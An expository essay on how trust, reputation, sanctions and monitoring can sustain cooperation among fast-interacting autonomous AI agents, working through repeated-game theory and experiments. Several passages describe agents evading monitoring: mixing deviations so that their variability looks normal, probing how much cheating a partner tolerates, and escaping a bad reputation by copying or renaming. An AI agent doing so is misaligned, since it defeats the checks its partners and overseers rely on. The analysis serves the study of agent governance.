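# Enforcing cooperation among fast-interacting autonomous agents: trust, reputation, sanctions and monitoring

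## The cooperation problem and the means of enforcing it

An autonomous agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions for a person or organisation, called its principal, without asking for approval of each step. Developers are building such agents to book travel, write software, give legal help and run parts of scientific projects. As agents multiply, they will increasingly deal with one another. For example, one agent may pay another for data, for computing time, or for giving up a reservation. The Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) predicts that these dealings will grow into an economic layer of their own, at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight.

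Most of these dealings give each side a chance to cheat. Suppose two agents agree to swap data sets. Each can send what it promised, or save effort by sending worthless filler. Game theorists model this as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects, and defecting benefits the player but harms the other. The payoffs below have the usual structure, with agent A's listed first in each cell and agent B's second.

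| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by defecting: 2 instead of 1 if B cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if B defects. The same holds for B. If the two meet only once and care only about these payoffs, both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

### Repeated play and the discount factor

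Repetition changes this calculation, because an agent's conduct now can affect how its partner treats it later. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent puts on the next period's payoff relative to this period's. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) traces discounting to time preference, meaning that a payoff now is worth more than the same payoff later, and to the chance that the game ends before the next period. If ρ is the rate of time preference per period and ω is the chance that the current period is the last, then δ = (1 − ω)/(1 + ρ).

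The simplest strategy that uses the future as a threat is "cooperate until the partner defects, then always defect", which game theorists call grim trigger. Suppose both agents follow it. An agent that keeps cooperating earns 1 in every period, which is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects gets 2 at once and 0 in every later period. Cooperation pays at least as well when

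1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

The threat is also credible, because an agent that expects the other to defect forever does best by defecting too, earning 0 a period instead of −1. The threshold equals the extra gain from one defection divided by the gap between a lone defector's payoff and the payoff when both defect, here (2 − 1)/(2 − 0). Agents must therefore be more patient when the temptation to defect is larger.

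The period length, D, is the time between one chance to act and the next. Wolitzky's (2024) MIT course slides, *Lectures 5–6*, relate it to the discount factor by δ = e^(−rD), where r is the interest rate. The threshold δ ≥ 1/2 then becomes D ≤ (ln 2)/r. At an interest rate of 5% a year, this allows periods of almost 14 years, so impatience about money would hardly ever stop two programs from cooperating.

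The risk that the relationship ends is a much more serious constraint. If it ends at a constant rate, that rate is added to r. If two agents' dealings break off at random after an hour on average, then r is 1 per hour, ignoring interest, and grim trigger sustains cooperation for any period shorter than about 42 minutes. Agents that act once a second have a discount factor of about 0.9997, far above what they need.

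That arithmetic makes cooperation look easier for fast agents because it assumes that the chance of a relationship ending depends on how much time passes. It may instead depend on how many transactions take place. If every transaction has a 60% chance of being the last between a given pair, δ is at most 0.4 however quickly one transaction follows another, and grim trigger fails. For an agent that draws a new partner from a large pool each time, δ towards any one partner is close to 0, so threatening to stop cooperating with that partner has little deterrent effect.

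A last round that both sides can foresee also undermines cooperation. Defection is the better choice in that round, as it is in a single meeting. Since both sides will defect then whatever happens earlier, good behaviour in the next-to-last round brings no later benefit, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Rasmusen contrasts a game that lasts exactly eight rounds with one that has a constant chance of ending after each round and lasts eight on average. After seven rounds, players in the fixed game have one round left, while those in the random game still expect eight more. An agent whose operator has announced its retirement date is in the fixed game, at least with partners who know the date.

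Clearing the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium at every discount factor, meaning that neither gains by changing its strategy alone. Under the folk theorem, the central result about repeated games, sufficiently patient players can sustain a very wide range of outcomes in fairly mild conditions. Rasmusen concludes that the theory places almost no restriction on what an observer might see over a finite stretch of play, and that anyone who predicts cooperation has to defend the prediction on other grounds. For AI agents, the evidence will have to come largely from experiments.

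### Exact, noisy, public and private monitoring

The threshold of 1/2 holds when each agent sees exactly what its partner did. Monitoring, which provides this information, is exact if it always reveals the true action, and noisy if a defection can produce a good signal or honest conduct can produce a bad one. In the data swap, a corrupted file may mean that the partner cheated or that the connection failed.

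Suppose that after each period both agents see one signal, good or bad. It is good with probability p if both cooperated and with a lower probability q if one of them defected. They play grim trigger and treat any bad signal as a defection. Wolitzky works out when this succeeds for a slightly different payoff table; the same steps applied to the table above give the condition

δ(2p − q) ≥ 1.

With exact monitoring, p is 1 and q is 0, and the threshold is again 1/2. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.5, the threshold rises to about 0.71. If p is 0.9 and q is 0.85, no discount factor is high enough, because a defection barely changes what the partner is likely to see. A defection's detectability is how much it changes the distribution of signals, and patience cannot always make up for low detectability. *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) gives a general bound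 on the strength of players' incentives that combines discounting with the precision of monitoring.

Even where the condition holds, grim trigger works poorly when signals are noisy. At p = 0.95, a false alarm occurs on average once every 20 periods, and the first one permanently ends cooperation even if both agents have always cooperated. Practical strategies therefore have to forgive some bad signals, which weakens the deterrent.

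Noise also complicates the link between speed and patience. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes three changes that are often treated as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter period over which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. With exact monitoring, all three have the same effect. With noisy monitoring, their effects differ, and shorter periods can make cooperation harder.

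Monitoring can also be public, where all players see the same signal, or private, where they may see different ones. Wolitzky illustrates both with firms that might secretly undercut each other. In one model, every firm observes the same market price, which depends on total output and random demand. In the other, each firm sees only its own sales. Both models are noisy because a fall in price or sales may come from a rival's cheating or from weak demand. In the first, the firms know what the others have seen, so they can start or stop a punishment together. In the second, a firm that retaliates may appear to its rival to have broken the agreement first.

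Private monitoring is the hardest case to analyse and probably the usual one between software agents that belong to different owners. It also requires each agent to know more about its partner. With exact monitoring, grim trigger needs only a discount factor above 1/2 on each side. As monitoring gets worse, strategies that randomise between actions become more important. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) points out that keeping a player willing to randomise requires rewards finely tuned to its discount factor, which an agent dealing with a stranger's program will rarely know.

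### Trust, reputation and sanctions

The means of enforcing cooperation differ in who must learn of a defection and who responds to it.

With informal trust, only the victim has to learn of a defection, and only the victim responds, by withholding future cooperation from the defector. Grim trigger between two agents is the pure case. Informal trust needs no institution or shared records, but the two parties must expect to meet again.

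With reputation, news of the defection reaches agents who were not party to it, and they respond by refusing to deal with the defector or by dealing on worse terms. This threat can deter defection even if the victim and the defector never meet again, because the defector's future dealings with everyone are at stake. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extended the folk theorem to communities whose members change partners over time. Such a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if every agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates these labels systematically.

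Kandori also gives an example in which cooperation survives although each agent knows only its own experience. Cooperation is enforced by contagion. An agent that suffers a defection starts defecting on its later partners, who do the same to theirs, and cooperation eventually collapses for the original defector too. The example shows that cooperation is possible under these conditions, but it is a poor design for a real system. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020) note in *Sustaining Cooperation* that a single slip or mistaken observation can set off the same collapse.

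A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent or its principal for defecting, such as a fine, a lost deposit or exclusion from a market. The enforcer, whoever has the power to impose that penalty, has to learn of the defection and responds in place of the victim or the community. Sanctions can change the outcome of a single meeting, even if nobody expects another deal. In the table above, a fine of more than 1 that always follows a defection makes cooperation the better choice even when δ is 0; if the enforcer catches only half of all defections, the fine has to exceed 2. The enforcer needs something to seize and a reason to act. Acemoglu and Wolitzky build their model around the second requirement, since punishing lowers the enforcer's own payoff too.

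The literature does not always separate sanctions from reputation this strictly. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a unit of a course on cooperation among AI systems, describes sanctioning as a way to crowd-source punishment among group members, which also covers much of what reputation does. Losing future business still differs in practice from losing a deposit, and the difference matters most for an agent with little future business to lose.

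Real systems mix these methods. In an example from the same course unit, a government issues verified identities to agents, which use them to avoid partners with a bad history. Human merchants have also combined methods. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the economic historian Avner Greif's comparison of two medieval trading communities. The Maghribi traders relied on private arrangements, while their Genoese rivals relied on public institutions, which Greif argued became more efficient as the scope for trade expanded. This is some evidence that sanctions gain an advantage as markets grow, but it comes from merchants who each had a single body and name, which software agents may not.

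### What is distinctive about software agents

Speed is the most obvious difference. Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, so humans will often be unable to oversee them in real time and safeguards must be in place beforehand. They cite the precedent of high-frequency trading, where interacting algorithms probably caused the flash crash of 2010, a sudden market collapse. They consider "high-frequency negotiation" between personal assistants a plausible next step. The trading programs of 2010 were far simpler than current AI agents, so the comparison supports the worry about speed more than it supports any particular forecast.

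Many different people and organisations will control the agents in a large market, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that no single party may be able to see the state of the whole market. An agent with a million possible partners has dealt with almost none of them, so most of what it knows about a new partner has to come from others.

The most important difference between software agents and people may be that agents can be copied. An operator can start a second copy of an agent in seconds, or delete one with a bad record and launch the same program under a new name. Trust, reputation and sanctions all assume that the party who later faces the consequences is the one that defected. A trader who cheats can also move to another town, but moving is much harder than restarting a program. Copying is also useful, because if a thousand agents run identical code with identical instructions, the conduct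 of one is evidence about the rest.

Software can record every message it sends and receives, so monitoring can in principle be much closer to exact than in most human commerce. But the complete log often sits with someone else, such as the company that runs the marketplace or hosts the model, while each agent sees only its own side. Monitoring of the same deal can then be nearly exact for the host but noisy and private for the two participants. Even a complete log may prove only that a file arrived at a certain moment, not that the data in it were any good.

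The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* (2024) summarises discussions among researchers from industry, universities and non-profits. It lists the preconditions for governing agents: the means to identify them, track what they do and respond to unwanted behaviour. Copying makes agents harder to identify. Good logs make them easier to track, at least for whoever holds the logs. The participants also expected competition to favour companies that reduce human oversight, which would leave automatic rules to handle more of the response. The same means of governing agents can sustain harmful collusion, since a price-fixing ring also depends on its members detecting and punishing anyone who departs from the agreed price.

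### Points in dispute

Advocates of trust, reputation and sanctions disagree mainly over these questions:

- When agents see one another's conduct imperfectly, does faster interaction help cooperation or undermine it?
- Can a shared record of conduct replace repeated dealing between the same partners, if the agents in the record can lie about each other or change their names?
- Who should impose sanctions, and what gives that party a reason to impose them fairly?
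- Can a penalty bind an agent that its operator can copy, alter or replace, or does it have to fall on the principal?
- Do actual AI agents respond to these incentives in the way the theory assumes?
- How much monitoring does enforcement require, does a central party have to do it, and what could that party do with the power it gains?

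## Informal trust between repeat partners, and what speed does to it

### The case for frequent dealings

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist who ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, advised encouraging two parties to cooperate by having them meet more often. When the next meeting is sooner, the partner's reaction is too, so it counts for more in today's decision. The Overcoming Bias post *Continuous Cooperation* adds that it is hard to make people live longer or care more about the future, and often much easier to have them interact more frequently.

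Frequent dealing can sustain cooperation even when the gain from defecting is large. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each side 1 and mutual defection gives 0, as before, but a lone defector gets 100 and its victim gets −99. Under grim trigger, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ) and defection is worth 100, so cooperation requires a discount factor δ of at least 0.99. At an interest rate of 10% a year, two parties who deal once a year have a discount factor of e^(−0.1), or 0.905, and cooperation fails. If they deal once a week, the discount factor is 0.998 and cooperation succeeds, as it does for any period shorter than about 37 days.

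The interest rate is the same in both cases, but a cheat in the yearly relationship can profit for longer before the victim responds. If payoffs build up at a steady rate, a defector collects a full year's gain in the yearly relationship and 1/52 of that in the weekly one. For two programs whose dealings break off at random after an hour on average, the same condition requires a period of at most 36 seconds, which software can easily meet.

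This optimism rests on the folk theorem, which Lehrer and Solan (2018) state for exact monitoring in *High frequency repeated games with costly monitoring*. As the discount factor approaches 1, the payoffs that players can sustain in equilibrium come to include every feasible combination that gives each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents, subject to a technical condition on the payoffs. In the data swap from the previous section, an agent can always secure 0 by defecting, so two patient agents can sustain full cooperation, at 1 each. They can also sustain an arrangement in which A openly cheats in one period out of four and both cooperate in the rest. A then averages 1.25 and B averages 0.5, which B accepts because the alternative is 0.

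Informal trust has other advantages that the payoffs don't include. It needs no institution, so there is no authority that could abuse its position. When dealings are fast, a cheated agent also loses little before it stops dealing with the cheater, so agents can try out strangers with small transactions.

### Experiments in continuous time

People in laboratories behave much as this argument predicts. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas that lasted 60 seconds. Payoffs accumulated throughout, and each player could switch between cooperation and defection at any moment. In most versions of the game, the median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90%. Control groups with the same payoffs and matching procedure, but with the minute divided into eight separate rounds, cooperated less than half as much. In one-shot games, cooperation was close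 to zero.

Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of rounds within the minute. Cooperation rose almost linearly as the rounds became shorter, and with one-second rounds it came close to the continuous-time level.

These results are more striking because everyone knew when the game would end. By the argument about a foreseeable last round, cooperation should have unravelled backwards from the end. Speed seems to weaken that argument by making it less profitable to defect just before the partner does. A player who defects one round earlier gains extra payoff for only that round. If a minute is divided into eight rounds, that gain is an eighth of what a full minute of unanswered defection would bring, and with sixty rounds it is a sixtieth. Friedman and Oprea read their data as support for theories in which the ability to respond quickly stabilises cooperation.

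The subjects were human and could see exactly what their partner was doing. For software agents, being able to see this is the more doubtful of the two conditions.

### What goes wrong when signals are noisy

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce studied a partnership in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and see only a shared, noisy signal of what happened. A lower interest rate always helps them cooperate, as it does with exact monitoring. But when the interest rate is already low, more frequent moves and faster reports both make cooperation harder.

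A worked example shows why. If the payoffs in the data-swap table are hourly rates, steady cooperation earns each agent 1 an hour and a lone defector earns 2. Both agents see an alarm, such as a corrupted file, once an hour on average if both cooperate and five times an hour if one of them defects. Their dealings would end anyway after ten hours on average, so r is 0.1 per hour.

Suppose that the agents see each alarm at once and can change their conduct at any moment.

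1. An agent that starts to defect gains an extra 1 an hour and causes four extra alarms an hour.
2. To deter it, each alarm has to carry some risk of ending cooperation for good. The smallest risk that works is 1 in 30.
3. Honest agents also set off an alarm every hour or so. They therefore lose cooperation by accident after 30 hours on average, if nothing else ends the relationship first.
4. Allowing for these accidents, the average payoff is 0.75 instead of 1.

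Greater patience does not raise the average payoff of 0.75. If the relationship lasted a hundred hours on average, a risk of 1 in 300 per alarm would be enough to deter defection, but the agents would be exposed to accidents for ten times as long. The average payoff does not depend on the interest rate. It is 1 − g·f/(h − f), where g is the extra gain from defecting, f is the alarm rate when both cooperate and h is the rate when one defects.

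Now suppose that the agents learn the number of alarms only at the end of each hour, and consider ending cooperation only if there were four or more. Honest agents reach four in about 2% of hours, while an agent that defects for the whole hour reaches it 73% of the time. If the chance of ending cooperation after such an hour is roughly even, an agent gains nothing overall by cheating, even for a few minutes. The average payoff rises to about 0.92. Four alarms together are much better evidence of cheating than any single alarm, so fewer honest agents are punished.

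The delay is essential to this scheme. If the agents could watch the count as it grew, an agent that had seen no alarms for fifty minutes would know that four were very unlikely in the last ten, and it could cheat for the rest of the hour at little risk. If the count stayed hidden and the agents also had to behave the same way for the whole hour, they could wait for six alarms before reacting, and the average payoff would exceed 0.99.

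The result is different when the shared signal reports good conduct, such as a buyer's program confirming that the data improved its results. Suppose the earlier rates are reversed, so that confirmations arrive five times an hour if both agents cooperate and once an hour if one defects. The only sign of cheating is now silence. In any one second, the chance of silence is 99.86% if both cooperate and 99.97% if one defects. Punishing a silent second severely enough to deter cheating would therefore punish honest agents almost as often as cheats, and would destroy more than cooperation is worth. Silence over a full hour is far more informative, because its chance is under 1% if both cooperate and 37% if one defects.

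| Average payoff under a simple cut-off rule | Alarms | Confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reports, conduct can change at any moment | 0.75 | 0 |
| Hourly reports, conduct can change at any moment | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Hourly reports, conduct fixed for the hour | above 0.99 | 0.98 |

Delaying reports can undermine cooperation when relationships are short. If dealings break off after one hour on average instead of ten, hourly reports on alarms cannot sustain cooperation, because a punishment that comes half an hour later, if it comes at all, is too weak a threat. Immediate reports still give 0.75. The advice to pool reports therefore suits partners who expect to deal with each other for much longer than the reporting interval. It also does not account for the ordinary uses of prompt information, such as resending a corrupted file.

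Accidents do so much harm in this example partly because the punishment hurts both sides. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in a game with a single good-or-bad signal. The signal cannot show which player deviated, so the players can respond to a bad one only by destroying value. If the signal points to one party, they can instead shift value from the suspect to its partner, which two agents might do with a refund. False alarms then move money back and forth between honest partners with little loss to the pair, and the ceiling of 0.75 no longer applies. This is a reason for software agents to use signed messages and separate logs, which help show which side caused a fault.

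### Which signals survive at high speed

Fudenberg and Levine (2005) extended the comparison to other kinds of signal in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. In their model, a long-lived player faces a series of partners who each play once. Fudenberg and Levine regard this as essentially equivalent to the symmetric partnership of Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, because the players in both cases cannot punish one side by rewarding the other.

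They compare rare, separate events with a running total of many small ones, such as total sales or average response time. When the period becomes very short, the best possible outcomes are as follows.

| What the players observe | Best outcome |
|---|---|
| Rare events that suggest cheating | Some cooperation |
| Rare events that suggest honest conduct | No cooperation |
| A running total whose average depends on conduct but whose variability does not | No cooperation |
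| A running total that cheating makes more erratic | Nearly full cooperation, if the interest rate is also low |
| A running total that cheating makes steadier | Some cooperation |

The failure in the third row follows from how random noise builds up. Over a period of length D, cheating changes the total in proportion to D, but the typical size of the noise grows only with the square root of D. If an hour of cheating lowers the total by one standard deviation of the hourly noise, a second of cheating lowers it by only one sixtieth of a standard deviation of the noise in that second. The players could keep false alarms rare by reacting only to extreme readings, but over such short intervals cheating hardly changes how often those readings occur.

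A change in variability is much easier to detect quickly than a change in the average. If cheating doubles the standard deviation, it does so over a second as well as over an hour. Readings more than four honest standard deviations from the average then make up about 0.006% of an honest agent's readings and 4.6% of a cheat's. Partners who react only to such readings can deter cheating and rarely punish anyone by mistake. For example, erratic response times might expose an agent that secretly passes part of its work to a cheaper service, even if its average response time barely changed.

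Fudenberg and Levine call the case where conduct doesn't change variability a knife-edge, because even a small effect on variability can change the outcome sharply. But their analysis gives the long-lived player only two actions. They note that a player with more choices may be able to mix its deviations so that the variability looks normal, and they leave the consequences open. A capable AI agent that knows how its partner monitors it would have good reason to look for such a mixture.

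Running totals are also less of an obstacle when both partners are long-lived. Fudenberg and Levine cite work by the economist Yuliy Sannikov in which such partners sustain some cooperation even though their actions affect only the average. The signals in his model distinguish one player's conduct from the other's, so each can gain when the other loses.

### A bound on what information can support

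All of these examples compare the information that a period yields with the weight that players give to the future. Sugaya and Wolitzky express the comparison in one inequality, which holds for any way of deviating in any equilibrium:

deviation gain ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

- The deviation gain is what a player would add to its payoff in a single period by deviating, averaged over the whole course of play with less weight on later periods.
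- The factor δ/(1 − δ) measures how much the future counts. It is 1 when δ is 0.5, 99 when δ is 0.99 and 999 when δ is 0.999.
- Detectability measures how far the deviation changes the distribution of signals. For each possible signal, take the difference between its probability under honest play and under the deviation, and divide by the probability under honest play. Detectability is the average square of that number under honest play.
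- Payoff variance is how much the player's payoff per period varies over the course of equilibrium play. If both agents cooperated for ever regardless of the signals, their payoffs would never vary, the right-hand side would be zero, and nothing would deter a deviation.

The square root makes the bound much stricter than earlier ones, in which the possible gain grew in proportion to 1/(1 − δ). Earlier work bounded the strength of a player's incentives in a single period, while Sugaya and Wolitzky bound the average across periods. Players can agree that a great deal will depend on conduct in one period, but conduct in other periods must then matter less. The inequality applies whether the signals are public or private, and even if a neutral mediator sees all of them and advises the players.

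Their main example uses the data-swap payoffs. After each period there is one signal about each player, and it matches the player's true action with probability π. The detectability of a switch from cooperation to defection is (2π − 1)²/[π(1 − π)], and the average payoff of the two players cannot exceed the larger of 1/2 and

1 − (1/5) × [(1 − δ)/δ] × [π(1 − π)/(2π − 1)²].

If the signals are 51% accurate, detectability is 0.0016. At a discount factor of 0.99, the upper bound on the average payoff is then 0.5, and the two players can never cooperate at the same time. At 0.999, the bound rises to about 0.875, and both can cooperate at the same time in at most three quarters of the rounds. With exact monitoring, a discount factor of 0.5 was enough for full cooperation. If the signals are 90% accurate, detectability is about 7, and the bound at a discount factor of 0.99 is above 0.999, so it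 hardly restricts the average payoff.

Whether speed helps now depends on how shortening the period affects detectability. Suppose δ is 0.99 with one-second periods, so the relationship lasts about 100 seconds on average. The table compares two assumptions. In one, each act produces its own signal, which stays 51% accurate however fast the acts come. In the other, information arrives at a fixed rate per second, so a tenth of a second yields a tenth of the detectability.

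| Period | Discount factor | Bound if each act stays equally detectable | Signal accuracy if information arrives at a fixed rate | Bound if information arrives at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.99 | 0.50 | 51% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.999 | 0.87 | 50.3% | 0.50 |
| 0.01 seconds | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 50.1% | 0.50 |

If each act stays equally detectable as partners speed up, Axelrod's advice to interact more often works even when signals are very poor, because a hundred poor signals a second add up to good evidence. But if information arrives at a fixed rate, acting faster makes each act harder to detect, which cancels the gain in patience. Cooperation then depends on how much the partners learn about each other over the life of the relationship, and acting faster doesn't increase that.

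Software agents will probably meet both situations, sometimes in the same deal. A program can immediately check whether every file has the promised format and size. But whether the data are any good may become clear only when someone uses them, and the pace of that use doesn't depend on how fast the files arrive. Limited checking capacity has a similar effect, because a buyer that can test only a hundred files an hour learns no faster when the seller sends a million.

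The inequality gives a necessary condition. Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse for public monitoring in which each player's conduct generates a separate signal. If detectability is large enough relative to 1 − δ, and no signal is extremely rare, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that both prefer to mutual defection.

The gap between the two results is wide. In a version of Sugaya and Wolitzky's example with very short periods, an average payoff of 0.9 requires the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ to be at least 2, while their proof that 0.9 is attainable requires a ratio of about 340. In the fixed-rate case above, the ratio is about 0.16 at every speed, so the relationship would have to last more than twelve times as long for 0.9 to become possible. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe the high-frequency limit as a borderline case that depends on details.

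### When checking has a cost

The signals discussed so far have been free. Lehrer and Solan study players who can see a partner's action only by paying for an inspection, at a price that stays the same however short the period is. Shorter periods make each transaction smaller, so an inspection eventually costs far more than the transaction it covers is worth. Their examples come from human affairs, such as a tax audit, which takes much the same effort even when it covers one person and one year.

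Lehrer and Solan show that having to pay for inspections reduces cooperation, even if each inspection costs little compared with the value of the whole relationship.

1. Take the highest payoff that agent A could get in any equilibrium, and suppose that the agents are playing the equilibrium that delivers it.
2. If A inspects B now, A has to recover the cost later, because a single transaction is too small to cover it. A's payoff from the next period onwards would then have to be higher than its payoff today.
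3. A's payoff today is already the highest possible, so A does not inspect.
4. B can work this out, and does whatever pays best at once. In the data swap, that is to defect.
5. A therefore earns at most 0 now and cannot expect more than its highest payoff later. The highest payoff consistent with this is 0.

The same reasoning applies to B, so two agents that care a lot about the future still end up defecting permanently. The damage can be smaller in other games. In general, each player can get no more than a long-lived player would get against a series of partners who each play once. Reducing the price slightly does not help, because the result holds for any fixed price once the period is short enough.

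Keeping the cost of an inspection in proportion to the size of a transaction does help. Lehrer and Solan point out that the folk theorem holds again when the two are of similar magnitude. Agents could achieve this with cheap automatic checks, or by combining many small transactions into a larger one. Their model also assumes that an inspection reveals only the partner's current action, but a program can keep a log, and one inspection of it may cover thousands of earlier transactions. That would weaken the argument considerably if the partner cannot alter the log before the inspection.

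### Not knowing how patient the partner is

Many of the cleverer strategies for noisy games rely on exact knowledge of the discount factor. Cavounidis and colleagues instead look for strategies that remain best responses for every sufficiently high discount factor, which they call Blackwell equilibria. Two agents that know only that both are patient could follow such strategies safely.

The answer depends heavily on monitoring. With exact monitoring, a version of the folk theorem still holds, and in the prisoner's dilemma grim trigger is enough. With a noisy public signal, agents can still use simple threats, but they generally can no longer randomise between cooperation and defection unless they have a shared random draw to coordinate on.

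Randomising can make cheating easier to detect. In an example from Cavounidis and colleagues, the public signal is good 90% of the time if both players cooperate, 80% if one defects and 10% if both defect. A lone defection is therefore hard to spot. If the partner also defects now and then, a player that cheats risks a joint defection, which usually produces a bad signal. But rewards that keep a player willing to randomise at one discount factor fail to do so at another.

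Private monitoring, where each agent sees only its own noisy signal of its partner's action, makes cooperation even harder to sustain. If the errors in the two signals are independent, the only Blackwell equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. When both agents are supposed to cooperate, an agent that sees a bad signal concludes that it is an error and learns nothing about what its partner saw. It therefore has no reason to start a punishment and lose future cooperation, and without punishment the partner has no reason to cooperate. Agents can avoid this outcome only if they are indifferent between punishing and forgiving, which again requires an exact discount factor.

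This is a demanding standard. Agents that accept a small loss from an imperfect strategy, or that can tell each other what they saw, may do much better. The assumption that errors are independent is also questionable for software, since a network failure may damage both sides of an exchange at once.

Correlated errors can help sustain cooperation. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) tested this in *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* with 144 students, 136 of whom were included in the analysis. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an 80% chance of continuing after each round, and they could chat for two minutes before each new game. After every round, both players saw one signal about each player's action, and each signal was wrong 20% of the time. In one group, the errors were independent. In the other, the two signals always matched if both players had chosen the same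 action, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected.

In theory, correlating the players' signals makes cooperation much easier to sustain, although each signal is no more accurate than before. Cooperation by grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least 0.81 when errors are independent. With correlated signals, players can instead punish only when their signals differ, which lowers the minimum to 0.54. The experiment used a discount factor of 0.8, so in equilibrium only the group with correlated signals could cooperate.

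More than half of the subjects in that group understood the value of the correlation and used it, but they did not cooperate more than the others. Those who relied on mismatches mostly punished at the first one and never forgave, while the subjects with independent signals tended to overlook bad signals and keep cooperating. A partner can exploit this leniency, and a program can do so by testing how many bad signals it can send before the other side reacts.

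## Reputation shared among agents that may never meet again

Grim trigger fails when an agent draws each new partner from a large pool, because losing any one partner barely affects it. When agents share reputations, cheating one partner puts business with every later partner at risk, so an agent's incentive to cooperate depends on how long it expects to stay in the market. If it deals once a second and expects to stay for an hour, its discount factor towards the market as a whole is about 0.9997, even if it never meets the same partner twice.

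Advocates also value reputation because it needs no force. Nobody has to hold a deposit from an agent or have authority over it. Other agents only have to choose their partners carefully, which they would want to do anyway. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, doubt that reputation can govern AI agents, but they explain that it helps strangers estimate how a partner will behave and gives the partner a reason to behave better.

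### How often partners must know the record

Evolutionary biologists call this kind of cooperation indirect reciprocity. An agent helps a stranger because third parties will hear of it and help the agent later. In the usual model, the donor loses c and the recipient gains a larger amount, b. The data swap has this structure, with c = 1 and b = 2, so if both sides cooperate, each loses 1 and gains 2.

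Nowak and Sigmund (1998) showed in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* that cooperation can last only if the chance of knowing a recipient's record exceeds c/b, where c is the donor's loss from helping and b is the recipient's gain.

1. Suppose that agents help everyone except those they know to have defected, and that a partner knows any given agent's record with probability q.
2. An agent that always cooperates earns b − c per deal.
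3. An agent with a record of defection pays nothing and still receives b from partners who don't know its record. It earns (1 − q)b per deal on average.
4. Cooperation pays better when b − c > (1 − q)b, which simplifies to q > c/b.

In the data swap, more than half of all partners must therefore know the record. This threshold falls to 10% if a data set costs one cent to prepare and is worth ten cents to the recipient, and rises to 80% if it is worth only 1.25 cents.

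In the same game, grim trigger between two agents requires a discount factor of at least c/b. The reputation condition replaces the chance of meeting again with the chance that a stranger knows the agent's record. It assumes that records are accurate and leaves out whatever an agent gains before its first defection becomes known.

### Enforcement without records

Kandori's contagion strategy, in which victims of a defection start defecting too, needs no records. Among fast agents, it could destroy cooperation within seconds. Suppose a million agents pair up at random once a second. After one defection, real or mistaken, the number of defecting agents roughly doubles every second at first, and 20 seconds later almost nine in ten are defecting.

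In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) found a less fragile version. The players use a shared random draw to decide when a punishment ends, so cooperation can recover, and the outcome remains nearly efficient when mistakes are rare. Software agents could easily share such a draw, but each punishment would still fall mostly on agents that had done nothing wrong.

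Agents can target punishment better if they pass on the defector's name. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who can observe and talk to only their neighbours in a network. After a defection, the defector's neighbours send out the name with random numbers that help others detect a false message. If the network stays connected when any single player is removed, everyone eventually learns the right name, and patient players can sustain the full range of outcomes in the folk theorem. Otherwise, one player may be the only link between two parts of the network and can stop the news from crossing.

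Benso's proof considers one deviating player at a time, an assumption that several agents under one owner could break by lying together. It also requires a player that broadcasts to several neighbours to send them all the same message.

### What a record has to contain

The simplest record counts how often an agent has cooperated. Strategies that rely on this count are called image scoring, and under them justified punishment lowers an agent's score as much as cheating does. If agent C refuses to cooperate with D, a known cheat, C's score falls just as it would if C had cheated an honest partner. C can protect its score by cooperating with D, but then D escapes punishment. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) reviews later work showing that image scoring does not keep cooperation stable once players make errors.

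A better record takes the partner's standing into account. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa compared possible rules and identified eight, now called the leading eight, that support cooperation despite errors. According to *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), cooperation becomes almost universal when a whole population adopts one of them. The table shows how judgements under the leading eight differ from those under image scoring.

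| What the agent did | Image scoring | Leading eight |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated with a partner in good standing | Good | Good |
| Defected on a partner in good standing | Bad | Bad |
| Defected on a partner in bad standing | Bad | Good, if the agent was in good standing itself; otherwise the rules vary |
| Cooperated with a partner in bad standing | Good | The rules vary |

The first row also allows forgiveness, since a defector can recover its standing by cooperating with a good partner.

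Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect reciprocity, image scoring, and moral hazard*, found that a minimal form of reputation can sustain cooperation if each individual's social network changes over time. In their model, players who check reputations can stably coexist with players who help everyone.

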